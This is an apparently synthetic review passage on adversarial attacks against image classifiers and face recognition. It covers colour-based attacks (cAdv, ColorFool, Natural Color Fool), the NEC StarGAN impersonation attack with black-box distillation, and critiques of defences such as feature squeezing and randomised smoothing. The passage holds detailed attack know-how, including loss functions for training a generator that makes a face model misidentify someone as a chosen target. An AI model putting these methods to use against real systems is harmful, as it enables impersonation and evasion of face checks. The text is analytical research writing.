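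*Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes other simplifications. One reduces the number of possible values for each colour channel. At 4 bits, each channel has 16 levels, spaced 17 units apart on the 255-point scale. Values of 100 and 102 both become 102, so a two-unit change caused by noise disappears. If an attack changes a value from 50 to 200, the change survives because those values become 51 and 204. A second method, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, usually 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels. A third averages similar patches found over a wider area.

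The 2-by-2 median filter raised a classifier's average accuracy against noise attacks on ImageNet from 2.8% to 68.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 69.7% to 65.4%. The attackers in this test did not know about the filter. *Feature Squeezing* does not recommend using a single squeezer as a defence. It instead compares the classifier's output before and after squeezing, and flags the picture if the two differ too much. A recoloured picture that keeps its wrong label after squeezing could also pass this check.

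Bhattad and colleagues made cAdv images that fooled ResNet50 and reported that they remained effective after JPEG compression at quality 75 and against five feature squeezers. They also tested the images on a ResNet152 that other researchers had adversarially trained on noise. The cAdv variants fooled it about 10 to 19% of the time, compared with 1.38% for a noise attack. The defended model resisted most of the recoloured images, but these were made using another network, and an attack using the defended model's own weights would be a harder test.

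*Natural Color Fool* allows a more detailed comparison because it also reports errors on untouched images. The table gives the percentage of images that each model mislabelled. All the attacked images were made on Inception-V3 and transferred to the other models.

| Model and defence | Untouched | Hue-saturation shift | ReColorAdv | cAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, no defence | 11.4 | 45.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
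| VGG-19, JPEG compression | 17.4 | 52.7 | 26.9 | 30.6 |
| VGG-19, pictures turned grey | 26.7 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 29.2 | 55.6 | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| ResNeXt, adversarially trained, with denoising | 19.8 | 50.1 | 24.3 | 33.1 |
| Inception-V3, adversarially trained | 7.7 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 20.3 |

cAdv raised VGG-19's error rate by 12 percentage points with no defence and by about 13 after JPEG compression. Compression therefore removed none of the attack's effect, and it also made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. For the three adversarially trained models, cAdv raised the error rate by 12 to 14 points.

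Turning the pictures grey cut the increase in error rate to about one point, as expected, since cAdv changes only colour. The hue-saturation shift and ReColorAdv can also change a pixel's lightness, and they still raised the error rate on grey pictures by 7 and 8 points. But VGG-19 was trained on colour pictures, and turning them grey reduced its accuracy more than cAdv had. A model trained on grey pictures, like the one in Laidlaw and Feizi's test, would lose less accuracy, and cAdv cannot defeat it by changing lightness the way ReColorAdv did. An attacker who knew about the defence would have to use a different attack.

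### Vision transformers

All the targets in the original study were convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and uses attention layers to weigh the patches against one another. Sahay's 2021 workshop paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, adapted cAdv to these models. Sahay replaced the colourisation network with ColTran, which is itself a transformer, and used the target's attention to decide which parts of the picture to change most.

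With access to the models' weights, the attack caused three sizes of vision transformer to misclassify in about 92 to 93% of cases. A hybrid model with a ResNet50 as its first stage failed in 90% of cases when both parts were attacked at once. The paper does not give the number of images and did not test human viewers. Sahay observed that larger colour changes held up better against defences but made the pictures less realistic, so the successful attacks may include pictures that a person would find odd.

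*Natural Color Fool* tested cAdv in the harder case, where the attacker has no access to the transformer. Two small vision transformers, ViT-S and DeiT-S, mislabelled 34.4% and 30.4% of the images that cAdv made using ResNet-18. They mislabelled 13.3% and 5.8% of the unaltered images, so the attack raised their error rates by 21 and 25 percentage points. It raised the error rate by 34 points on ResNet-50, which is closely related to ResNet-18.

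## Recolouring region by region: ColorFool and Natural Color Fool

cAdv relies on a colourisation network to estimate which parts of a picture could plausibly have another colour. ColorFool, which Shamsabadi and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, uses a short hand-written rule instead. It leaves people unchanged, keeps vegetation, sky and water within set ranges, and lets everything else take any colour.

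### How ColorFool chooses colours

A segmentation network first marks the regions of the picture. Shamsabadi and colleagues used one trained on ADE20K, a collection of scenes labelled with 150 kinds of region. The attack then converts the picture to CIELAB and adds random shifts to the two colour channels, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow). On trial n out of at most N, each pixel changes as follows:

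(L, a, b) → (L, a + (n/N) · δ_a, b + (n/N) · δ_b)

The shifts δ_a and δ_b are the same for every pixel in a region. The attack draws them at random from these ranges:

| Region | Range for δ_a | Range for δ_b | Where a full shift leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | no change |
| Vegetation | −128 − l_a to −u_a | −l_b to 127 − u_b | between green and yellow |
| Water | −128 − l_a to −u_a | −128 − l_b to −u_b | between green and blue |
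| Sky | −128 − l_a to −u_a | −128 − l_b to −u_b | between green and blue |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | any colour |

Here l and u are the region's lowest and highest original values in that channel. If a lawn's values run from −40 to −10 in a and from 10 to 45 in b, then δ_a can be anything from −88 to 10, and δ_b anything from −10 to 82. Even the largest shifts keep every pixel on the green side of a and the yellow side of b.

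If the label has not changed, the attack draws new shifts and tries again with a slightly larger n. If N = 1,000 and the draws are −60 and 40, trial 250 applies a quarter of each shift, so a lawn pixel with a = −20 and b = 30 moves to a = −35 and b = 40. Like the hue-saturation shift, ColorFool needs only the label that the classifier returns. It varies at most eight random numbers, two for each of the three restricted regions and two for everything else, so as the formula is written, a wall, a car and a dog in the same picture all receive the same shift.

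The ranges for sky and water are loose enough to include a vivid sea-green, and a full shift also pushes an orange sunset towards green or blue. The final conversion to RGB can also make a pixel lighter or darker, because many combinations of lightness and strong colour do not exist in RGB and the conversion has to cut off values that are too large or too small.

### Success on ImageNet

Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks with 3,000 ImageNet pictures, three from each class. On untouched pictures, AlexNet, the oldest of the three, had an accuracy of 51.7%, ResNet18 64.9% and ResNet50 72.6%. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label changed.

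| Attack, and the model it was aimed at | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on ResNet18 | Tested on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool, ResNet50 | 91.7 | 34.8 | 59.2 |
| ColorFool, ResNet18 | 22.3 | 93.4 | 54.3 |
| ColorFool, AlexNet | 11.4 | 14.7 | 99.5 |
| Hue-saturation shift, ResNet50 | 88.9 | 54.0 | 76.9 |
| Hue-saturation shift, AlexNet | 35.9 | 43.1 | 99.4 |
| Basic iterative noise, ResNet50 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 8.7 |
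| Basic iterative noise, AlexNet | 8.8 | 9.2 | 94.4 |

An attack counts as a success here if it changes the model's original answer, even if that answer was wrong. AlexNet was wrong about nearly half the unaltered pictures, so some of the successes against it may have corrected a mistake.

ColorFool pictures made to fool ResNet50 transferred much better than noise did, but those made to fool AlexNet fooled ResNet50 only 11.4% of the time, hardly more often than noise. This is probably largely because ColorFool stops as soon as it fools the model it is attacking. Its colour shifts grow with each trial, so it fools a weak model such as AlexNet while the change is still small. ResNet50 takes more trials to fool, so the pictures that succeed have changed more. The hue-saturation shift can change the hue by any amount on its first trial, and its less natural pictures transferred better than ColorFool's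 in every pairing.

Protecting the sensitive regions lowered each of ColorFool's success rates by only one to three percentage points. Shamsabadi and colleagues measured this by testing ColorFool-r, a version without protected regions. Aimed at ResNet50, ColorFool-r succeeded 94.8% of the time, and its pictures fooled the other two networks 36.2% and 60.8% of the time.

ColorFool picks colours at random, so its success might depend on luck. To check this, Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of 13 pictures. The pictures on which it always fooled the classifier usually needed few trials, and most runs on a given picture ended with the same wrong label. ResNet50's mistakes therefore depended more on the picture than on the particular random colours.

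### Filters and defensive training

The detection test used the before-and-after comparison from *Feature Squeezing*, with colour-depth reduction, median filtering and JPEG compression as the filters. For each filter, Shamsabadi and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 5% of untouched training pictures.

On photographs of 60 kinds of privacy-sensitive scene from Places365, 75% of the ColorFool pictures aimed at ResNet50 went undetected, compared with 5% for basic iterative noise. The detection filters smooth out fine detail, and ColorFool adds almost none. The choice of regions made little difference, as 73% of the pictures made with the hue-saturation shift and 72% of those made with ColorFool-r also went undetected. Any attack that changes broad areas evenly would probably do well in this test, even if its colours looked odd.

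They also attacked a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10 with a defence called prototype conformity loss. Ordinary training mainly rewards a network for giving the right class the highest score. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that this helps an attacker if the outputs reachable from pictures of different classes overlap. The defence therefore pushes the network's internal features for each class into their own region, as far as possible from the others, as *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) explains. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, when the attacker can query the target model.

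| Training | Basic iterative noise | Hue-saturation shift | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 86.7 | 99.4 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 56.0 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| The same, plus adversarial training on noise | 50.0 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

The defences nearly halved the success rate of noise attacks but did not reduce that of recolouring. The hue-saturation shift even did ten points better against the most heavily defended model. The defence relies on an analysis of how far an attack of a given strength can move a picture's features, and a shift that can turn a beige wall purple is far outside the range these models were trained for. Shamsabadi and colleagues did not test a defence trained on recoloured pictures.

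### What NIMA can and cannot show

To support their claim that the colours look natural, Shamsabadi and colleagues presented sample pictures and scores from NIMA, a network that rates photographs. Fazlija and colleagues point out that Shamsabadi's team relied on this automatic score and did not ask people.

In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) retrained image-classification networks to predict how people would rate a photograph. The network predicts the share p_s of raters who would give each score s from 1 to 10, and the photograph's overall score is the mean, Σ s · p_s. The training ratings came from AVA, a collection of about 255,000 photographs from online contests, each rated by about 200 amateur photographers. Talebi and Milanfar trained a separate model for technical quality on TID2013, which contains 3,000 images made by applying distortions such as blur, noise and heavy compression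 to 25 originals.

NIMA rates a picture without comparing it to the original, so it cannot measure whether a wall has changed colour. It predicts how much contest photographers would like the result, and they may like a wall that has been turned purple. When Talebi and Milanfar tried the contest-trained model on edited photographs, it also tended to give higher scores to high contrast and sharpened detail.

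NIMA's predictions are rough for individual pictures. On AVA, they correlated with people's mean ratings at 0.52 to 0.64, depending on the network, so they accounted for about a quarter to two fifths of the variation. Most AVA ratings are close to 5.5, and the predictions cluster there too. A gap of 0.1 between two attacks' average scores over thousands of pictures may be a real difference in NIMA's output but mean little to a viewer.

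ColorFool's ImageNet pictures had a NIMA score of 5.24, against 5.23 for the originals, and its Places365 pictures scored 5.22, against 5.02. Shamsabadi and colleagues concluded that the attack does not reduce perceived quality. But ColorFool-r, whose colours they call unrealistic, scored 5.24 on both collections. The scores did not reflect the difference between protecting skin and sky, as ColorFool was designed to do, and ignoring them.

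So NIMA can detect when an attack has made pictures generally less attractive or damaged them in ways that resemble NIMA's training examples, but it can't show that the colours suit the objects or that nobody would notice the editing.

### Natural Color Fool: colours from real scenes

In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan and colleagues made three objections to ColorFool. Its list of sensitive regions reflects the intuition of the people who wrote it, and other people might choose different regions. It does not control colours in regions outside that list, and the results there are often distorted. It also searches only by random trial, without using the gradients of a model that the attacker can download.

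The second objection matters most for ImageNet, where the main object is often an animal, a fruit or a tool. ColorFool treats all of these as "everything else", so it may turn a lion blue while keeping the grass around it a natural colour. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that crowd workers preferred a global filter to ColorFool.

Natural Color Fool replaces the list with a library of colours taken from photographs. For each of the 150 ADE20K classes, Yuan and colleagues grouped the objects in the training photographs into 20 clusters by colour. They picked one object at random from each cluster and stored its colour distribution (the proportion of each colour in the object). The library therefore has up to 3,000 distributions.

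To attack a picture, the method goes through these steps:

1. A segmentation network finds the classes in the picture, and the attack draws one of the 20 stored distributions for each.
2. It mixes these into one target distribution H, weighted by the area that each class covers. If a car fills 30% of the picture, its colours make up 30% of H.
3. It recolours the whole picture so that its overall colours resemble H.
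4. It repeats this for 50 random draws and keeps the version that comes closest to fooling a substitute model, or fools it most strongly.
5. It adjusts the recolouring rule in 15 small steps, following the substitute's gradients.
6. It starts again from new draws, ten times in all, and keeps the best result.

The recolouring in step 3 uses CIELAB values:

x′ = T(x − μ_x) + μ_H

Here x is a pixel's three values, μ_x is the picture's average colour and μ_H is the average colour of the target. T is a 3-by-3 matrix that stretches and rotates the spread of colours to match the target's. If Σ_x and Σ_H are the covariance matrices, which record how much the three values vary and how they vary together, T has to satisfy T Σ_x Tᵀ = Σ_H. Many matrices do, and the method uses

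T = Σ_x^(−1/2) · (Σ_x^(1/2) Σ_H Σ_x^(1/2))^(1/2) · Σ_x^(−1/2)

which is the one that moves colours the least overall. With a single channel, T is just the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose a picture's b values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, and the target's have a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 16. Then T is 2, and a pixel with b at 14 moves to 2 × (14 − 10) − 20 = −12.

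Natural Color Fool chooses target colours for each region from a library sorted by object, but it uses the same T and the same two averages for every pixel. As under ReColorAdv, pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. If the attack draws red for a car and blue for the sky, the formula ensures that the picture as a whole has the right average and spread of colours, but not that the car turns red. ColorFool applies its changes region by region, though with far less information about what colours things have.

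Steps 4 to 6 measure success much as ReColorAdv does, by comparing the substitute's highest score for a wrong label with its score for the right one. During the gradient steps, no entry of T may move more than 0.2 from its starting value, which keeps the result close to the colours the library supplied.

### How well Natural Color Fool transfers

Yuan and colleagues used four convolutional networks in turn as the substitute model, and tested the pictures made on each one against eight other models. On average, the models misclassified 54.5% of the pictures made with Natural Color Fool. The hue-saturation shift came second with about 39.5%, and ColorFool reached about 28%. These figures include ordinary mistakes, which the models made on about 12% of the untouched pictures.

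The table shows the error rates, in percent, for pictures made on ResNet-18.

| Model tested | Untouched | Hue-saturation shift | ColorFool | cAdv | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 11.4 | 46.9 | 27.8 | 40.8 | 72.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 37.0 | 22.9 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 19.2 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
| ViT-S | 13.3 | 44.5 | 35.5 | 34.4 | 53.0 |
| DeiT-S | 5.8 | 22.2 | 9.2 | 30.4 | 32.8 |

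Natural Color Fool's lead is large against convolutional networks and small against DeiT-S, a vision transformer, and it disappears in some other pairings of substitute and target. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, the hue-saturation shift fooled ViT-S slightly more often than Natural Color Fool did (46.6% versus 45.3%). With ViT-S as the substitute, cAdv did better on DeiT-S (32.8% versus 25.9%). Using three convolutional networks together as substitutes raised Natural Color Fool's success rate on ResNet-50 to 71.6%.

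Yuan and colleagues also measured the effects of the library and the search separately. With attacks crafted on Inception-v3, ResNet-50's error rate rose from 7.5% to 24.2% after a single random recolouring from the library. Picking the best of 50 raised it to 33.0%, the repeated starts to 39.1%, and the gradient steps to 47.7%. When they removed the library and kept only small adjustments to the original colours, the rate was about 14%, which suggests that the size of the colour change matters a great deal.

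JPEG compression barely reduced the attack's effect on VGG-19, although Yuan and colleagues also reported that cleaning the pictures with some defences made the attack stronger. VGG-19 mislabelled 57.7% of the attacked pictures without a defence and 62.6% after compression, but compression also makes it mislabel more untouched pictures. Compared with the error rate on untouched pictures, the attack added about 46 percentage points without compression and 45 with it. The adversarially trained ResNeXt with denoising did little better, mislabelling 60.1% of the attacked pictures, about 40 points more than for untouched ones. Turning the pictures grey reduced the attack's effect on VGG-19 to about 11 points. Some effect remained because the matrix T can change lightness as well as colour.

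The evidence that Natural Color Fool's images look natural is weaker than the evidence that they transfer. Yuan and colleagues provided samples and two sets of NIMA scores, in which their images scored 4.94 against 5.03 for the originals, and 4.36 against 4.46. They labelled the first set "technical" and the second "aesthetic", but said the first came from the model trained on AVA, which Talebi and Milanfar used for aesthetics. The labels, including the one on cAdv's score of 4.72, are probably swapped. When Fazlija and colleagues asked people to rate images from six attacks, Natural Color Fool got the worst average, −1.687 on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real).

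A likely reason is that real colours are not necessarily right for a particular object. A red that suits one car in ADE20K can end up on a road or a bird, because the recolouring applies to the whole picture. The 150 classes also have to cover ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so quite different things may share a set of colours. Yuan and colleagues also note that 20 distributions per class may be too few to cover all the colours an object can have.

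### Faces

ColorFool can't fool a face recognition system by itself, because it leaves people's colours unchanged. Such a system normally crops the picture to the face before computing an embedding. If the segmentation works, the attack changes only the background left at the edges of the crop, and a well-trained system should give that little weight. Natural Color Fool could recolour a face, since it doesn't exempt people, but Yuan and colleagues tested it only on object classifiers. A face also leaves much less room for colour changes than a wall does. Hair and lips can plausibly take many colours, but skin has a narrow range, so an attacker who wants to change a face a lot has to edit particular features.

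## Changing hair, makeup and glasses with a translation network: the NEC study

Kakizaki and Yoshida, researchers at the Japanese technology company NEC, attacked face recognition by editing hair colour, makeup and eyeglasses. They trained an image-translation network to make these edits so that a face recognition model would mistake the person for someone the attacker had chosen.

### How StarGAN edits a face

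The NEC study used a modified version of StarGAN (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017). Earlier methods trained a separate network for each change, such as black hair to blond, so switching freely between four looks took twelve generators. StarGAN replaces these with a single generator G, which takes a photograph x and a label c for the wanted look and returns an edited photograph G(x, c).

The training data don't include matching photographs of the same person with black hair and with blond hair, so the generator has no target image to reproduce. It learns from three losses instead.

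The realism loss compares the scores that the discriminator D gives to real and generated pictures:

L_real = mean D(x) − mean D(G(x, c)) − 10 · L_pen

D learns to increase this quantity and G learns to decrease it, which G can do only by making pictures that score higher. L_pen penalises scores that change too steeply between real and generated pictures, which keeps training stable.

The label loss checks that the edit has happened. The discriminator has a second output, D_c, which learns from labelled photographs to estimate the probability that a picture has a given look. The generator minimises

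L_label = −ln D_c(c | G(x, c))

If the label asks for blond hair and D_c gives the result a 20% chance of being blond, the loss is 1.6. At 90% it is 0.1.

A generator could satisfy both losses by returning a picture of some other blond person. The reconstruction loss discourages this:

L_rec = ‖x − G(G(x, c), c₀)‖₁

Here c₀ is the label of the original photograph. The generator turns a black-haired woman's hair blond, then back to black, and the loss adds up the absolute differences between the final picture and the original. To keep the loss low, the generator has to preserve her face, pose and background well enough to restore them. But the loss doesn't measure whether a person would still recognise her in the blond picture.

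StarGAN produces only one result for each photograph and label. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) lists this as a weakness, along with StarGAN's tendency to change only local areas, and explains that StarGAN v2 replaced the labels with style codes that allow varied results. Local changes suit an attacker who wants to keep the rest of the face unchanged. Having only one result is a disadvantage, because if the blond version of a photograph fails, the generator can't produce a different one.

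### Adding a target identity

Kakizaki and Yoshida added a fourth loss, which depends on the face recognition model under attack. Let z_i be the raw score that the model gives to person i for the edited picture, and t the person the attacker wants to impersonate. Then

L_id = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , κ )

The inner part of the loss is the highest score among the other people minus the target's score. If the target scores 2.1 and somebody else scores 4.6, the loss is 2.5. Kakizaki and Yoshida set κ to −0.3, so training lowers the loss until the target leads by 0.3, and a larger lead doesn't lower it further. At that lead, the target is only about 1.35 times as probable as the runner-up.

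The full objective for the generator is

L_G = L_real + 1 · L_label + 10 · L_rec + λ · L_id

while the discriminator minimises −L_real plus the label loss on real photographs. The weights of 1 and 10 are the ones Choi and colleagues used. The new weight λ was 0.2 in the smaller of the two experiments and 0.5 in the larger one. The face recognition model's own weights stay fixed, and the training uses its gradients to adjust the generator.

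None of these terms directly favours pictures that look like the original person. DIAT, an earlier translation method that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, did have such a term, which kept the output's features in a face recognition network close to the input's. A similar term in this attack would work against L_id, because it would pull the features towards the original person while L_id pulls them towards the target.

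The loss is defined for a particular target t, so each generator can impersonate only one person. But it works on new photographs without further optimisation, unlike SemanticAdv, which edits a network's internal feature maps separately for each picture. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, had already trained a generator in this way to add noise to images, using the same form of loss with κ set to zero. Their generator, AdvGAN, produced 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with more than three hours for a method that optimised each image. Once trained, it no longer needed access to the target model.

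### White-box results on 10 and 100 people

The experiments used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes. Kakizaki and Yoshida picked 10 people at random for one experiment and 100 for the other. They used two public face recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, training the classifier on top of each with 20 photographs of each person and keeping the remaining photographs for testing. They trained a generator for every possible target in the 10-person experiment, and for each of five randomly chosen targets in the 100-person experiment.

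The table gives the percentage of test photographs that the model assigned to the target when the attacker had the model's weights. The first number is the average over targets, and the number in brackets is for the hardest target.

| Edit | VGG16, 10 people | ResNet50, 10 people | VGG16, 100 people | ResNet50, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 85 (70) | 95 (75) | 98 (97) | 96 (92) |
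| Makeup | 83 (65) | 94 (66) | 98 (96) | 96 (94) |
| Eyeglasses | 83 (74) | 93 (78) | 96 (94) | 86 (50) |

Kakizaki and Yoshida summarise this as a success rate of about 90%, which is high for a targeted attack on photographs held back from training. But some people were much harder to impersonate than others. For one of the five targets in the 100-person experiment, adding eyeglasses fooled ResNet50 only half the time.

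VGG16 was easier to fool when it chose among 100 people than among 10, even though the target had to outscore 99 others instead of nine. This doesn't show that longer lists are less secure, because the 100-person generators were trained with two and a half times as much weight on the identity loss and for longer (500,000 epochs, by the paper's count, against 300,000). The five targets may also have been easy ones.

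### What ordinary editing does to recognition

To separate the effect of the attack from that of the edits, Kakizaki and Yoshida also trained StarGAN with λ set to zero. This version changed the person's look but was not trained to fool the face recognition model.

| Accuracy (%) | VGG16, 10 people | ResNet50, 10 people | VGG16, 100 people | ResNet50, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 97 | 100 | 95 | 96 |
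| After ordinary StarGAN edits | 85 | 93 | 73 | 75 |
| Loss, in percentage points | 12 | 7 | 22 | 21 |

The NEC researchers concluded that the models are robust to simple changes in appearance. This is hard to reconcile with the 100-person results, in which the models failed on about a quarter of the edited photographs even though nobody had designed the edits to cause errors. An attacker who only wanted to avoid being recognised would succeed fairly often with an ordinary edit.

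However, ordinary editing explains very little of the success at impersonation. In the 100-person experiment, VGG16 misidentified 27% of the photographs with ordinary edits. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the other 99 people, VGG16 would identify about 0.3% of the photographs as any one target, far below the attack's 96 to 98% success rate. The mistakes were probably less evenly spread, and the paper doesn't report how often VGG16 identified ordinary edits as the target, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

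### A list of people is not a verification system

The models assigned every photograph to someone on their list, so an edited photograph only had to resemble the target more than it resembled any of the other 9 or 99 people, even if it was a poor match.

Suppose a verification system measures distance as FaceNet does and accepts anything up to 1.1. An edited photograph might be at a distance of 1.5 from the target's stored picture and at least 1.6 from everybody else's. A system that returned the nearest person on its list would name the target, but the verification system would reject the photograph. L_id contains no acceptance threshold, so training doesn't push the generator to make the match closer once the target leads by 0.3. The 90% success rate therefore doesn't measure the chance of passing a face check at a border or on a phone.

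The edited photographs showed enrolled people, so the attackers in this test were also on the list. Kakizaki and Yoshida did not test whether an outsider could pass as someone enrolled. Kakizaki later co-wrote *Toward practical adversarial attacks on face verification systems*, which *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* (2022) cites.

### Attacking a model by copying it

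Kakizaki and Yoshida also tried two attacks that do not need the target's weights. In the simpler one, a transfer attack, they trained the generator against one of the two networks and showed its pictures to the other. The second network recognised the pictures as the chosen person 22 to 35% of the time with 10 people and 28 to 38% with 100.

The 100-person result is more impressive than the smaller experiment's, because random guessing would hit the target only 1% of the time rather than 10%. The attacker still had considerable help, since both models covered the same people and the attacker's substitute could therefore already recognise the target and all the rivals. The narrow lead that L_id requires may have reduced transfer, since a slightly different model could easily reverse it.

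For the other attack, they used dynamic distillation, which Xiao and colleagues had introduced with AdvGAN. In distillation, the attacker sends photographs to the black-box model b, records its outputs, and trains a local network φ̂ to reproduce them. The attacker knows the weights of φ̂, so they can attack it as a white box.

A copy trained only on ordinary photographs may not agree with the original on adversarial ones, which are what the attack depends on. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained the copy and the generator alternately. In the face version, each round has two steps:

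1. Send both ordinary photographs and the generator's latest edits to the black-box model, and update the copy to reduce H(φ̂(x), b(x)) + H(φ̂(G(x, c)), b(G(x, c))), where H is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs.
2. Keep the copy fixed and update the generator and discriminator against it, using the full objective.

If the generator finds an edit that fools only the copy, the next round trains the copy on the target's output for that edit, and the generator has to find a different one. In Xiao and colleagues' test on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, AdvGAN succeeded 10.3% of the time with a copy trained only on ordinary images and 78.5% of the time with the alternating method.

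The table compares the two black-box attacks on faces in the 100-person experiment. The numbers are average success rates in percent.

| Edit | VGG16, by transfer | VGG16, by copying | ResNet50, by transfer | ResNet50, by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 32 | 89 | 28 | 73 |
| Makeup | 30 | 82 | 33 | 69 |
| Eyeglasses | 38 | 84 | 36 | 71 |

Copying recovered most of the attack's success with full access to the weights, but it requires many answers from the target. Kakizaki and Yoshida trained for 200,000 epochs and did not count the queries. If an epoch here means one batch of 32 photographs, the black-box model had to process 6.4 million edited pictures. A public service could limit queries or notice the traffic long before that. The method also gets more information from a model that returns a score for every person than from one that only accepts or rejects.

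Fitting the copy closely to one model may also make the resulting pictures less effective against other models. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), which proposes a successor to AdvGAN, criticises the original for limited transfer.

### Do the pictures still show the same person?

Kakizaki and Yoshida showed crowd workers 100 pairs, each with an original photograph and its adversarial version, and asked whether both had "the same personal identity". Five workers judged each pair, and 76.6% of the answers were yes.

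The researchers took this as evidence that the attack preserves identity. But about 117 of the 500 answers were no. Those could have come from about 23 pairs that nearly every worker rejected, or been spread thinly over most of the pairs, and the average doesn't show which. In the first case, nearly a quarter of the sampled pictures would fail the requirement that a person give the altered image the same label, and the success rates above would include pictures that had come to look like somebody else.

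It is also hard to know what a good score would be, because the study had no pairs of unedited photographs of one person, and none with ordinary StarGAN edits. Without these, it can't separate the workers' usual mistakes from those caused by the attack. The side-by-side display probably made workers more likely to answer "yes", because both pictures had the same pose and background. Kakizaki and Yoshida also claim that the pictures look realistic, but they didn't ask the workers about this.

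### Randomised smoothing

Kakizaki and Yoshida also argued that their edits are large enough to get past certified defences. They tested this against the version of randomised smoothing from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still calls the method the state of the art in certification, because it works on large networks of any design.

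Smoothing turns a classifier f into a vote. It makes many copies of a picture x, adds random noise ε to every pixel value of each copy, and classifies them all. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an attacker changes the picture by an amount δ that is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies before and after the change are spread over nearly the same range of pictures, and the vote can't shift much. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the winning class has a share p of the votes for x, its share for x + δ is at least

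Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever

‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. If σ is 125 on the 255-point scale and one person gets 90% of the vote, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 160. No change with an L2 size below 160, whether from noise, hair dye or glasses, can then alter the answer.

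Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses a first set of noisy copies to guess the winner, then n more to find a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α. Kakizaki and Yoshida used 100 copies for the guess, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. They retrained the 10-person models on noisy photographs, then ran the test on them with σ at 125 and at 255.

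### Were the edits larger than the certified radii?

All the certified radii were below 630, but this reflects the settings of the test more than the strength of the models. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n) = 0.9931. This limits R to about 308 for σ = 125 and about 628 for σ = 255, so even a perfect model would have stayed below 630. Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 copies, which would have raised the limit for σ = 255 to about 970. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certification typically takes tens of thousands of copies.

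Kakizaki and Yoshida then report the average L2 size of the edits made to fool VGG16 as 14,739 for hair colour, 461,290,430 for makeup and 3,589,136 for eyeglasses, and conclude that every edited picture lies outside the certified radius. The makeup and eyeglasses figures are impossibly large for L2 distances. The models take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values between 0 and 255, so the largest possible L2 distance, between an all-black and an all-white picture, is 255 × √150,528, or about 98,900.

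The numbers are most likely squared distances, without the final square root. The paper does not say this or include the calculations below. The commas in the printed list may also be misplaced. The same digits can be read as 14,739,461 for hair, 290,430 for makeup and 3,589,136 for glasses. The table gives the square roots under both readings.

| Edit | Root of the number as printed | Root with the digits regrouped |
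|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 121 | 3,839 |
| Makeup | 21,478 | 539 |
| Eyeglasses | 1,895 | 1,895 |

The regrouped numbers make more sense. An L2 distance of 121 would mean an average change of about 0.3 per pixel value, which is too little to turn black hair blond. Makeup should also change a picture less than new hair does. The ResNet50 numbers follow the same pattern and give almost the same root for makeup, 539.

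Under either reading, one of the three edits has an average size below 630, so the printed figures don't support the claim that every picture lies outside the certified region. If the regrouped reading is right, the claim seems to hold on average for hair and eyeglasses but is doubtful for makeup. It could still be true for makeup, because 628 is only the upper limit for a radius when σ is 255. A picture needs at least 98.3% of the vote to have a radius of 539 at that σ, and few photographs may reach that share with such strong noise. When σ is 125, no radius can exceed 308.

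The numbers might also be another measure, such as sums of absolute changes. The regrouped makeup figure would then imply an L2 distance of at least 749, which is above the limit. But the hair figure would mean an average change of 98 for every value in the picture, including the background, which seems far too large.

The proof doesn't cover edits outside the radius, but even an edit well outside it may not fool the smoothed model. Kakizaki and Yoshida compared the sizes of their edits with the radius but did not report how the smoothed models classified the edited faces. They list bypassing a certified defence among their contributions, but also acknowledge that the defence isn't broken, because it was meant to cover only small changes. A guarantee against new hair colours would need a measure of size other than L2 distance.

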